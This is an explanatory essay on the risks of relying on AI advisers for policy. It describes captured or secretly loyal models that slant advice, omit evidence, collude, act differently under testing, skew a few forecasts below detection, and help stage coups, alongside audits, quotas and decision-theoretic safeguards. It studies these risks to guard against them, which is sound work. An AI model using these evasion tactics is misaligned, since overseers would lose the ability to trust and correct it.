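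The tobacco example shows that the truth can eventually prevail, but that it can take decades. For most policies, a delay is harmful but tolerable, because a later government can change the policy. But learning the truth about a dangerous AI model would be no use after the model had escaped human control. How quickly the truth comes out probably depends on the type of deception. An invented football match is easy to look up, and the banned fans had a strong reason to check, whereas four missing test results are much harder to notice. The rival company would like to see the release delayed and might look for them, but it may not have access to the file.

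### A deliberately pessimistic assumption

The author acknowledges that the essay describes a bad case, in which AI systems try hard to convince people of particular falsehoods, training cannot easily stop them, different models collude, and nobody has taken precautions. If these assumptions are too pessimistic, developers might be able to train models not to cooperate with one another, or reward them for reporting their own lies. The author is more doubtful about training a model to seek the truth, because if earlier training has failed to stop it from deceiving people, there is no clear reason to expect more training to succeed.

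The essay also suggests precautions. Governments could avoid giving all copies of a model one huge shared memory, so that the copies would find it harder to coordinate. Outside researchers could test whether models lie and publicise the results widely enough to reach officials. The author doesn't think any of the measures clearly solves the problem.

The essay therefore supports a conditional claim, that if an adviser is very capable, captured and poorly guarded, it can probably steer important decisions. The essay gives no estimate of how likely such an adviser is, so someone who wants to accelerate epistemic tools could accept the whole argument and still think the chance is small.

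A commenter suggests another limit on the damage, which is that developers probably won't let their models say whatever they like about the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned. This might restrain a misaligned adviser, but it would also let developers control the answers that matter most to their profits.

### Advisers that serve somebody else

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The AI systems don't have to be misaligned for this to happen. One danger is that somebody gives them a secret loyalty.

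According to the report, the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. Suppose this executive has replaced most of the company's engineers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models do the same to the generation after that. By the time a ministry buys an adviser from the company, this loyalty may have been passed down through several generations. The ministry's tests might come too late to detect it, because earlier models could have worked hard to help the adviser pass.

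In April 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work. Once AI does that work, there may be few people left at the company to notice. Outside auditors could have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to the training data. But detection methods will improve too, and Forethought doesn't claim that secret loyalties are bound to escape them.

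A secretly loyal adviser could give its master its best help while deliberately performing worse for everyone else, and it could mislead his opponents about technology and strategy. If the minister asked it whether her ministry's tests for secret loyalties were good enough, she should not trust its answer.

The report's other concern about advice is that AI could help a leader seize power without deceiving that leader. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it to find weak points in the constitution, or to judge whether the army's AI systems would support a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, set in 2030, a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves runs the US government's only advanced AI project. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and his private AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He eventually declares himself head of state.

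Reeves's adviser serves the person it advises, so it isn't captured, but its loyalty is the problem. Even if all advisers were perfectly loyal to their users, and the minister had nothing to fear from her own, she would still have a good deal to fear from the president's. This is why the report recommends that AI systems refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, and that developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups.

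The danger of exclusive access is also a reason not to simply hold epistemic tools back. According to Forethought's 2024 essay, AI companies and governments will probably have a big advantage in developing these tools once AI is powerful enough to transform society, because they will have the best models. If nobody works on tools for everyone else, good advice may be available only to the people who would benefit from a coup.

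### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can lose control of their decisions without anyone planning it. It argues that governments look after their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry out orders. People can easily overlook how much this need protects them, because every state has had it. AI could remove the need by doing the work instead.

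The paper describes politicians who still officially make the decisions but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. They might need more AI to check the answers. A country that insisted on human judgement could fall behind its rivals, so even a government that disliked relying on AI would be under pressure to accept it. Politicians might no longer be able to realistically refuse AI advice, even though nobody required them to follow it.

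Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment" in the economy, in which people stop training for work they expect AI to take over. The same could easily happen in a ministry. If the AI adviser writes good briefings, the ministry has little reason to hire junior analysts. Ten years later it has few senior ones, and nobody left who can do without the adviser or judge whether its advice is sound.

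This argument doesn't depend on capture. People as a whole could lose influence even if every adviser did just what its user asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. A test of the minister's adviser for hidden aims would find none. Detecting the loss of influence would require a different measure, such as how many important decisions AI systems were effectively making.

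Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper describes a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, the paper includes the feedback that speeds the slide but leaves out the feedback that would slow it. People respond to what they expect a technology to do, so the prospect of losing control could provoke political movements and new laws well before anyone lost it. The 2026 petition by AI employees was one such response.

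The criticism is fair but not decisive. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and organise, and they answer that resistance in one area tends to fail under pressure from the others. For example, a company can spend its profits from AI on changing both the law and public opinion. Opposition may also be weaker on advice than on most other uses of AI, because people may never learn that an AI drafted a minister's decision, whereas they know when they have lost their jobs to one.

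### Emperors and their officials

Rulers have lost power before to the people who handled their papers. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses Chinese history to show how the practical ability to govern can pass to officials while the ruler keeps the right to decide.

After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry orders to their commanders because the civil service was too slow. Over time the eunuchs began to choose which reports the emperor would see first, so they could influence him without forging anything. If news of a famine arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision. Niu compares the eunuchs to software that searches a large collection of documents and passes on only the few it ranks as most relevant.

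The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for the throne. One person could not handle all the paperwork, so a group of secretaries came to attach a draft reply to each document. The emperor could approve the draft or write his own. Approving it was easy, whereas rejecting it meant working through the whole question again, so in practice the drafts became the decisions. The minister is in a similar position when her adviser hands her a polished recommendation. She may also expect more blame for a mistake if she overrode her adviser than if she followed the recommendation.

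Niu's most famous example fits less well. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that, everyone was afraid to contradict him. Niu compares this to sycophancy in AI models, but the Qin officials misled their ruler to please the chancellor, whereas a sycophantic model flatters the same person it misleads. Such a model leaves the minister badly informed without transferring her power to anybody.

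The comparison also fails in ways that favour the minister. She can ask her adviser the same question a hundred times with the details changed, using copies that don't remember the earlier attempts, and she can keep a record of every document it has read. An emperor could do neither with a chancellor. But a chancellor served one court and had rivals who wanted his job, whereas one AI model can advise every ministry and the companies they regulate. People could also guess at a chancellor's ambitions because they were human ones, while a misaligned system might pursue a goal that nobody has thought to look for.

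Niu also ran a small statistical test, using a public database of AI failures and covering ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country put more of its public services online, the database was less likely to include any failure there the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations' index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. Niu suggests that efficient digital governments may absorb their failures before the public hears about them. But the sample is tiny and the result could be due to chance. Niu accepts that the data can't show whether these governments hide failures or have fewer of them. Online services are also very different from AI advisers, so the historical cases support the argument better than the statistics do.

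One of Niu's remedies would address the slanted summary directly by having the software record each document it found but left out, with the reason. The minister's staff could then see that four test results were missing and ask why. This would work only if something other than the adviser kept the record.

### Better tools and higher stakes

The strongest objection to acceleration is that officials would follow a better adviser more often, so its capture could affect more decisions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the adviser is captured. If officials follow its advice on one major decision in five, there is a 1% chance that any given decision follows the advice of a captured adviser. If the tool improves and they follow it on four in five, the chance rises to 4%, even though the adviser is no more likely to be captured than before. Officials would also have less reason to check the adviser's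 work as it made fewer visible mistakes. Even Forethought, which wants the tools built early, counts trust lock-in as one of the two biggest risks.

Greater trust also increases the benefit of a loyal adviser, by the same factor as it increases the harm of a captured one. The objection therefore holds only if a captured adviser could do more damage with a few decisions than a loyal one could make up for with many. This is plausible for decisions about AI, because some may be irreversible and a captured adviser could choose which ones to slant. It is much less plausible for most other subjects, such as roads, where a government could usually repair the damage from bad advice.

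Accelerators reply that a leader without good tools is also easy to mislead. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* compares AI advisers to navigation systems and argues that people will steer much better with them than without. Tobacco companies, the critics' favourite example, misled governments and the public for decades without AI. The minister already has a long argument from a company that understands its model far better than her officials do. The company will keep using AI to write such arguments whether or not she has AI to help her read them.

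This is a good reply to the view that doing without an adviser is the safe choice, but a captured adviser could still be worse than a lobbyist. The minister knows who pays the lobbyist, and she can hear from another one on the opposite side. A captured adviser that summarised what both had written could shape what she learned from each. The case for a tool is therefore strongest when she still sees her other sources directly, as when she reads an AI's forecasts beside those of human experts, and weakest when she relies on the tool to summarise those sources for her.

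## Positions in between: which tools to speed up, and when to rely on them

Someone can want better AI forecasters next year and still not want a minister to rely on an AI system's unverified answer about what makes a new model safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden, who both argued in earlier essays for speeding up AI epistemic tools, hold roughly this view. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), they argue that the case for relying on a tool depends heavily on whether people can check that its answers are right.

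They start from the fact that AI is taking over the work of building AI tools. In 2024 the models were too weak for many epistemic tools. By 2026 many useful tools could probably have run on existing models, but nobody had put in the work to build them. Once AI systems can do that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly. The hard part will then be making sure that tools track the truth and that people trust the right ones.

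### How a tool can go wrong without anyone noticing

Suppose a ministry trains a briefing tool on officials' ratings. At first, officials prefer the more accurate briefings, because the worst drafts are muddled. After enough training the muddle is gone, and the easiest way to get a higher rating is to drop an awkward qualification. The ratings keep rising while the briefings get worse, and the ministry has no other measure to reveal this. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Forethought expects epistemic misalignment to arise in this way. A team working by hand might notice the problem after a few months, but an automated one could have done years' worth of optimisation by then.

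People could make enormous mistakes, such as handing the universe over to digital minds that feel nothing or mistreating digital minds that do feel. This could happen without a captured adviser, but a captured one could more easily mislead people on such questions because they can't check its answers.

Forethought thinks trust lock-in may be more likely to begin with a mediocre tool that arrived early than with one designed to manipulate people. People adopt the tool, adoption makes it look trustworthy, and its maker's commercial interests lead it to promote itself and disparage its rivals. Such a tool might be honest about everything else, but its developer has already captured its advice about which tool to use.

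People can't check everything a fast tool produces, so developers will be tempted to have AI systems do the checking. Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two trustworthy systems disagree, a third could examine the records of both and decide between them. But then someone has to check the third system too. Forethought calls this a regress, and asks how to ensure that subtle errors in the first systems shrink over time instead of compounding.

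Commenters on Joshua Clymer's post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* debated the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, imagined a foundation that expects advanced AI in 2050 for no good reason. It holds essay contests to find its own mistakes, but the judges always give the prize to someone who reassures them. Training can turn people's ability to recognise good answers into an AI system's ability to produce them, but these judges lack that ability, so a system trained on their approval would probably learn to reassure them rather than point out their mistakes.

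In reply, Clymer proposed extending trust in small steps. An AI system that faithfully imitates an excellent researcher doing three months of work would build and check one that can do six months of work. The new system would do the same for one that can do a year's work, and so on up to decades. Each system only has to judge one slightly better than itself. Getting from three months to 32 years takes seven doublings. If each doubling has a 5% chance of introducing a flaw that nobody notices, the chance of at least one flaw is 30%. But if each system also has a 50% chance of repairing a flaw it inherited, the chance that the last system is flawed is only about 9%.

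The lower figure assumes that the systems are really looking for flaws, which a captured system would not do. Clymer agreed that most of the problem for humans is preventing the early systems from faking good behaviour. Another participant doubted that people could tell when they had succeeded, since training a system not to show signs of scheming might remove only the signs. A third pointed out that the research group Ought had tried and failed to combine many short stretches of human work into a long one. Clymer said the scheme was only an illustration, and that in practice the early systems would probably learn from tasks with ground truth. That leaves Yudkowsky's question open for tasks without ground truth.

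### Forecasts, disputed facts and philosophy

Forethought is least worried about epistemic misalignment in forecasting. Known outcomes give developers something sound to train on, and a tool can build a public track record that persuades people to use it. Forecasts about the distant future are an exception, because their outcomes come too late to be useful for either purpose. A very trusted forecaster might also influence the outcome, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank, but Forethought thinks that problem is some way off.

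A good track record protects less well against capture than against error. Forecasters commonly measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Suppose an AI forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts a year, and on five important ones it reports a 10% risk when it has good reason to put it at 30%. Each of the five worsens its expected score by 0.04, so together they worsen its average for the year by 0.0002, which is too little for anyone to notice. Checking forecasts against outcomes can expose a tool that is generally inaccurate, but people would have to know which five forecasts to look at to catch this one.

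Many disputed facts are also checkable, so the main danger with misinformation trackers is misplaced trust. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) imagines tools that would add helpful context to misleading content anywhere on the internet, or automatically highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading. If millions of people relied on such a tool, it would have great power over what they believed. Building a good tracker used to take editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once automation makes computing power the main requirement, a propagandist can buy that as easily as anyone else. Forethought therefore thinks it may be more urgent to start early, and regards openness as especially important for these tools.

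Automated conceptual research is the hardest case, because a system that learns from people's approval may learn to be persuasive instead of right. One possible remedy is self-play, which lets the system improve without human approval. This worked for Go because the rules determine who wins. But if two copies of a system debate whether a safety argument is sound, the winner is the copy that convinces the judge, so the system may still learn to be persuasive instead of right. Forethought would like researchers to look for forms of self-play that they have reason to think lead toward the truth. It also worries that people will adopt tools for conceptual research before anyone can evaluate them.

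Wei Dai, whose work on this danger Forethought's essay cites, thinks the essay understates how much risk would remain. Dai believes that people can be confident of avoiding catastrophic philosophical errors only if they first understand what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Dai suggested that the leaders of AI companies might read the essay and conclude that the problem was manageable. One of the essay's two writers replied in the discussion under it that they hoped only to improve the odds, and that success would still depend partly on luck. The writer added that slower AI development would probably help, though even a very long pause would not make the risk very low. So someone can favour both accelerating epistemic tools and slowing AI development.

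### Where the minister's question falls

The minister's decision about the new model includes questions of every kind. If she allows the release, she can see whether outside researchers break the model's safeguards within a month. An inspector could check the company's records to find out whether it ran its forty tests. But no event or record will settle whether passing those tests is enough to show that the model is safe, because the worst effects might take years to appear and experts disagree about what would count as enough. Most of her decision depends on this last question, so the decision is closer to conceptual research than to ordinary forecasting.

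The evidence from human forecasters gives the minister no reason to assume that an adviser with a good record on short-term questions is right about long-term danger. In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, including specialists and "superforecasters", who are generalists with excellent records. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that people's accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the long-run catastrophes were. Thirty-eight questions aren't many, however, and AI systems may differ from people.

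She can't simply check the adviser against expert opinion either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The two groups discussed their differences for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither changed the other's views much.

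*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes two partial solutions to the problem that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve. The first is to include questions about early warning signs that are linked to the long-run danger and will resolve soon. The second, for the remaining questions, is reciprocal scoring, in which two separate teams of excellent forecasters each predict the other team's median forecast. The teams learn their scores within days, even on a question about 2050, so they have a reason to think carefully about questions that can't be checked yet. Reciprocal scoring would work badly with AI forecasters built on the same model, because they would predict each other almost perfectly whether or not they were right.

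### Conditions for trusting a tool

Forethought admits that it has no clear picture of how to solve epistemic misalignment, but it proposes several conditions that would make trusting a tool less risky. These conditions protect against different kinds of capture.

It recommends making the tools open to audit, so that outsiders can study how they work and measure their behaviour. Groups that disagree about whether a tool is trustworthy can then settle the matter by checking its records. Marchal and colleagues would go further and have an AI system show how it weighed conflicting evidence and state what would prove its conclusion wrong. The minister's adviser might have to state, for example, that its recommendation would change if outside testers got past the safeguards more than once in a thousand attempts. Such audits could well catch a developer that had instructed its system to favour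 the company's own models. They are less useful against an adviser with its own aims or a secret loyalty, because nobody can yet reliably detect these by examining the inside of a neural network. Marchal and colleagues also note that the reasoning current models display can be a plausible story made up to fit an answer they had already reached.

Forethought would also like the developers to be organisations whose incentives fit the public good. A developer that doesn't depend on advertising, political influence or sales of AI models has less reason to slant the advice. But even a well-intentioned developer could train a misaligned system by accident or be sabotaged by a foreign state. It would probably also have to build its tool on a large company's model, and the tool could inherit that model's flaws.

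Few organisations with good incentives can afford to build the best tools. Forethought suggests that the others focus on testing tools and publishing the results, which is cheaper and gives the big developers a reason to improve. Public tests can expose any form of capture, by anyone, as long as it affects the tool's answers during testing. They would miss an adviser that behaved differently when tested, or one that slanted its advice only when discussing a particular company's model. They also work best on questions with known answers, so they are least useful for conceptual research.

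The conditions offer even less protection against advisers that are loyal to users who would misuse them. An adviser that helped a president plan a coup could pass any audit of whether it served its user. Forethought treats this as a separate danger, in which whoever has the best tools uses them to get further ahead.

### What waiting costs

All this testing takes time, and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the problem on a much larger scale, in which AI systems take over nearly all the work of making later systems safe. The people responsible would be in a hurry, because a competitor might be about to build something dangerous. But people could defer to AI on some tasks while doing others themselves or keeping the AI under close control, and Redwood expects this partial deference to matter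 well before anyone defers completely.

Redwood would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. A more capable system may give better advice, but it is harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming undetected. Choosing a weaker one needn't slow the work much, since an AI about as good as the best human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast. It could also use some of the time saved to examine whether to hand over to a more capable successor.

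How long to spend on testing is a separate choice. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that some outside danger strikes before the adviser is in use, and a sound adviser would prevent it. The adviser has a 30% chance of being captured, and every three months of testing and repair halves that chance. If a captured adviser is as bad as the outside danger, the risks are roughly as follows:

| Months of testing | Outside danger strikes first | Adviser is still captured | At least one of the two |
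|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 9% | 15% | 22% |
| 6 | 17% | 7.5% | 23% |
| 9 | 24% | 4% | 27% |
| 12 | 31% | 2% | 32% |

With these invented figures, a year of testing is slightly worse than none, and the best choice is to stop after about four months. Better tests would help more than getting the timing exactly right. If they halved the chance of capture every six weeks, three months of testing would bring the overall risk down to about 16%. This is a good reason to speed up the tests even for someone who wants to speed up nothing else. (The minister might also make limited use of an adviser before she knows whether it is loyal, which can pay under some conditions.)

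Redwood Research also wants AI systems to develop the skills that safety work needs most, such as conceptual research and good judgement under uncertainty, ahead of general capability. A developer could then hand over to a weaker system, which would be less likely to be scheming. But this helps only if the developer stops at the weaker system. If it keeps training until a fixed date regardless, the resulting system will be just as capable in every other way and better at strategy.

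Redwood guesses that, with a good enough starting system, AI would have an above 90% chance of managing the risks successfully, even with a lead of only about a month. But Redwood mostly sets aside the possibility that the starting system is scheming, which critics of acceleration fear most. It also says that deferring to AI in a rush would be hugely risky, and that having more time for safety work would be much better.

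### Whether the useful tools are the safe ones

Critics of acceleration can object that it may be impossible to speed up only the safe tools. A reader of Forethought's essay points out that good research is largely a matter of working out what the problem is, what is already known about it and what follows, so a general method that made AI better at finding the truth would also make it better at AI research, perhaps by nearly as much. The reader doubts that the trade-off is quite that bad, and it is surely milder for some projects than for others. A public archive of past forecasting questions, for instance, helps AI research less than a new way of training models to reason. Even if the techniques don't spread, people who trust a company's excellent forecaster may come to trust its policy adviser too.

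People who favour speed have the opposite complaint, that the tools whose answers can be checked against ground truth may not be the ones leaders most need. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* observes that valuable forecasting questions tend to be hard, and that answering them is more like a research project than the few hours of work behind most public forecasts. A policy of accelerating only what people can easily check might give the minister excellent predictions about chip prices but no help in deciding whether to allow the release.

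Developers may already be making this mistake, even without a policy. A reader of *AI for epistemics*, another Forethought essay from April 2026, complained that AI was advancing quickly in mathematics and programming, where feedback is fast and easy to get, but had done little for philosophy or long-term strategy. The reader still couldn't give an AI system a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy opinion on its conclusions. If that continues, AI will develop faster while advice about what to do with it hardly improves. A writer of the scenario *AI 2040* thinks people should eventually hand most of their hard problems to AI systems, but concedes that making the systems good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

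The complaint is strong enough that leaving conceptual tools until last would be a mistake. Forethought and Redwood both want work on them to begin early, although Forethought also thinks these tools are the most likely to mislead people undetected. These positions are compatible as long as building a tool and relying on it remain separate decisions. They may not remain separate for long once the minister has to decide something by Friday and has an adviser that sounds wise about AI.

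## When it pays to rely on an adviser of unknown loyalty

The minister will still not know by Friday whether her adviser is loyal, but she can ask whether relying on it is a good bet. That depends on how likely it is to be loyal, how much good advice would help her, how much bad advice would hurt, and how often somebody would catch bad advice in time.

### A break-even rule

Let *p* be the chance that the adviser is loyal, *G* the gain from relying on it if it is, and *H* the harm from relying on it if it is captured. Let *d* be the chance that somebody catches bad advice before it does any damage. As a simple illustration, relying on the adviser pays if

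*pG* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*H*

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected harm. Suppose the minister is 95% sure that the adviser is loyal, and thinks a captured adviser would do 30 times as much harm as a loyal one would do good, so *G* is 1 and *H* is 30. If her staff would catch half of the bad advice, the expected gain is 0.95 and the expected harm is 0.75, so the net value of relying on the adviser is +0.20. If they would catch only a fifth, the expected harm rises to 1.20 and the net value falls to −0.25.

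Two people can therefore agree that the adviser is probably loyal and still disagree about whether to use it. With these stakes, the minister needs to be 96% sure the adviser is loyal if her staff catch a fifth of the bad advice, 94% sure if they catch half, and 75% sure if they catch nine-tenths.

The rule also helps explain why people disagree about what to work on. In the case where the staff catch half of the bad advice, making good advice 10% more valuable adds a little under 0.10 to the net value. One more percentage point of confidence in the adviser's loyalty adds 0.16, and raising the share of bad advice caught to 60% adds 0.15. But if a captured adviser would do only twice as much harm as a loyal one would do good, the extra percentage point adds just 0.02, and improving the advice adds more. So someone thinking about roads will want to make the adviser more capable, while someone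 thinking about the control of AI will want to test it.

A more capable adviser might also be harder to catch. If an upgrade raised *G* from 1 to 1.2 but cut the detection rate from 50% to 30%, the net value would fall from 0.20 to 0.09, even though the advice had improved.

All these figures compare the adviser with having no AI advice. The case for acceleration depends on what advice leaders would otherwise get, which could make the adviser look better or worse. Suppose leaders would otherwise use a general chatbot that is just as likely to be loyal, just as dangerous if it isn't, and only 60% as useful. If they catch a fifth of the bad advice from either system, the chatbot is worth −0.63 and the purpose-built adviser −0.25. The adviser would then be an improvement, although having no AI advice would be better than using either system. But if the adviser would displace human experts whose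 advice is worth 0.30, switching to it would be a loss even if its net value were +0.20.

If somebody else would deliver the same tool a year later, acceleration gains only that year's benefit. It may also lower *p*, the chance that the adviser is loyal, because hurried developers test less. If half of the bad advice is caught, a drop in *p* from 95% to 93% would lower the expected value from +0.20 to −0.12.

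### A doctor whose AI may be lying

The rule takes *G* and *H* as given. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) derives them from what an AI could say without being caught. In its example, a risky treatment would help 40% of patients and harm the other 60%, and the doctor can't tell which are which. She scores +1 for each patient the treatment helps, −1 for each it harms and 0 for each she doesn't treat. Treating everyone would average −0.2 per patient, so without more information she treats nobody and scores 0.

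Now suppose a blood test is positive for 40% of patients and negative for 60%. The doctor doesn't know what share of each group needs treatment, but the AI has that information. She asks it, and treats a group if the answer is at least half.

In the best case, the patients who test positive are exactly the ones who need treatment. A loyal AI tells her this, so she treats them and scores +0.4. A disloyal AI could tell her instead that nobody who tests positive needs treatment and that two-thirds of those who test negative do. She then treats the 60% who test negative, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6.

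The doctor can't catch this lie by checking the AI's answer against what she already knows. She knows that 40% of all patients need treatment, and the lie implies the same figure, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. She would have to find out what the treatment does for each group separately, which is what she was asking the AI. The minister could have the same trouble. If past records suggest that 40 in every 100 new AI models need a delay, a captured adviser could recommend delaying the 60 harmless ones and claim that 40 of those were dangerous, which would match the records exactly.

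Fudenberg and Liang have the doctor weigh the best case against the worst, and note that the weights can be read as the chances that the AI is loyal or disloyal. On that reading, with *p* as the chance of loyalty, using the AI is worthwhile on average if 0.4*p* > 0.6(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 60%. This is the break-even rule with a gain of 0.4, a harm of 0.6 and no chance of catching the lie.

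The 60% figure is somewhat low because its best case assumes a perfect blood test as well as a loyal AI. Suppose the test is equally likely to be perfect or worthless. If it is worthless, a loyal AI can't help the doctor, but a disloyal one can still talk the doctor into treating the 60%, causing a harm of 0.12. The average gain is now 0.2 and the average harm 0.36, so the doctor needs to be 64% sure that the AI is loyal.

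The stakes matter far more than this. In the example, a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If it did 30 times as much harm, a sensible doctor would treat only patients who were almost certain to benefit, and a claim about two-thirds of a group would no longer change her decision. But the AI could say that everyone who tests positive needs the treatment when none of them does, which would also fit the overall figure of 40%. She would lose 12 in the worst case and gain only 0.4 in the best, so she should use the AI only if she is about 97% sure it is loyal.

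### Limiting what the AI can influence

The doctor can use the AI partially, instead of fully or not at all, by giving it a test that is positive for slightly under 20% of patients. A loyal AI can then find her up to 20% who need treatment, for a score of about +0.2. A disloyal AI can get her to treat the wrong 20%, which lowers her score by about 0.2. It can't get her to treat the other 80%. To do that, it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which is more than 40% of all patients, and she would know that it was lying.

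| Chance that the AI is loyal | Ignore it | Test that marks just under 20% | Test that marks 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| 55% | 0 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| 60% | 0 | +0.04 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | +0.16 | +0.30 |

Limited reliance is best when the chance of loyalty is between 50% and 67%, and full reliance is best above that. The limit has to be tight, because if the test marked slightly more than 20% of patients, the lie about the other group would become believable again and the worst case would worsen from about −0.2 to about −0.4.

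In the revised version of *Friend or Foe* (2026), Fudenberg and Liang add a safeguard that doesn't require clever tests. The doctor fixes in advance how many patients she will treat, and the AI chooses only which ones. If she fixes the number at 40%, a disloyal AI can no longer steer her to the 60% group. The worst it can do is fill all the places with the wrong patients, so the harm falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the break-even chance of loyalty from 60% to 50%. It is much easier to check how many people a system selected than whether it selected the right ones, and regulators of hiring and lending already use such totals to decide which cases to investigate.

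Quotas can't help when the AI is more likely to be disloyal than loyal, because a smaller quota shrinks the gain and the harm together. Restricting what the AI knows can help even then. In another of the paper's examples, 4 in 9 patients would benefit, and the AI has a 3 in 8 chance of being loyal. With full information and a quota of 4 in 9, using the AI has an expected value of −1/9. Now suppose the doctor lets the AI choose one patient in six and gives it only information that can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can't identify any group in which fewer than a third would. A loyal AI picks only patients who benefit, so the doctor gains 1/6. A third of the patients a disloyal AI picks still benefit, so she loses only 1/18. The expected value of using the AI rises to +1/36, even though it is probably disloyal.

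A ministry could copy this arrangement by letting an adviser choose which five AI models get faster approval each year, but only from those that had already passed an independent inspection. A captured adviser would pick the five worst models that passed. The inspection would limit how bad those models could be, so the inspectors could not rely on the same adviser.

Fudenberg and Liang also work out which patients a doctor should use the AI for first. Suppose the treatment helps 4 in 9 patients under 40, 7 in 10 of those between 40 and 75, and 1 in 10 of those over 75. As the doctor becomes more worried about the AI, she should stop using it for the oldest patients first, then the middle group, then the youngest. The AI adds least for the oldest patients, because she already has a good idea of how to treat them, and most for the youngest, because there she is close to guessing.

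This advice is uncomfortable for the minister because it would have her rely on the adviser most where she knows least, and those may be the questions on which she is least likely to notice a lie. It makes sense for the doctor because all her mistakes are equally bad. If mistakes would be worst on the minister's hardest questions, as may well be the case with AI, she could be better off relying on the adviser least on those questions.

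### Trusting an adviser with one decision or with all of them

The doctor faces one kind of decision, but a government that adopts an AI adviser will probably use it for many kinds. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines when it makes sense to delegate decisions to an agent whose values may differ from one's own. In its framework, the answer depends on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, its value alignment (how closely its aims match those of the person delegating), and its reach (the range of options and problems open to it, which may be wider than that person's own).

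In their first example, put in the minister's terms, the new model is either dangerous or safe, and she thinks the two equally likely. She wins 1 if she bets on the right state and loses 1 if she bets on the wrong one, so either bet is worth 0 to her on average. The adviser gives an 80% probability to danger when the model is dangerous and a 90% probability to safety when it is safe. An adviser that shares her aims therefore picks the right bet every time, and delegating to it is worth 1, even though it is never certain. An adviser with the same beliefs that wanted her to lose would always pick the wrong bet, and she would lose 1. So for this single decision, she gains on average by delegating if the adviser is more likely than not to be on her side.

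To be willing to delegate every possible decision, the minister needs much more. Even if the adviser shares her values, she must have what philosophers call total trust in its beliefs. This means that whenever she learns that the adviser expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must then expect at least that amount too. For example, if she learned that it expected a delay to cost at least £1 billion, she would have to expect a cost of at least £1 billion herself.

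The main theorem covers advisers whose values may differ from hers. Write *t* for an adviser's type, meaning its beliefs and values taken together. Let *u* stand for the minister's values and *v*ₜ for those of an adviser of type *t*. E( … | *t*) is what the minister would expect if she learned that her adviser was of type *t*, and Eₜ( … ) is what the adviser expects. Then she should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if, for every type that she thinks possible and any two actions *a* and *b*,

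if E(*u*(*a*) | *t*) > E(*u*(*b*) | *t*), then Eₜ(*v*ₜ(*a*)) > Eₜ(*v*ₜ(*b*)).

If she learned exactly what her adviser believed and wanted, the adviser would have to prefer whatever she then preferred, whichever type it turned out to be. It also follows that if the adviser thought one event more likely than another, she would have to think the first at least as likely as the second.

The extended version of the paper, by Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), gives the proof and the conditions it needs. The adviser must know its own beliefs and values, and when it is indifferent between two actions it must be capable of choosing either. The minister must be able to bring about either of two outcomes for certain, and must prefer one to the other. The proof relies most on the condition that the possible actions include combinations, such as doing one thing if it rains and another if it doesn't.

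The proof runs roughly as follows. Suppose the adviser might be of a type that would release the model when the minister, knowing its type, would delay. Imagine a decision between two plans that differ only if the adviser is of that type, in which case one releases the model and the other delays it. An adviser of that type will choose the release, which is worse for the minister, and with any other type the choice makes no difference. She would therefore do better to make this decision herself. This is true however unlikely the bad type is, so even a 1% chance of capture rules out delegating everything.

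Whether to audit the adviser is close to being such a decision. If the adviser is loyal, an audit costs a little money and changes almost nothing. If it is captured, the audit may save the minister from it. The same goes for keeping a few human analysts who can work without the adviser. She should not leave these choices to the adviser, even if she trusts it with nearly everything else.

### Why imperfect advisers can still be worth using

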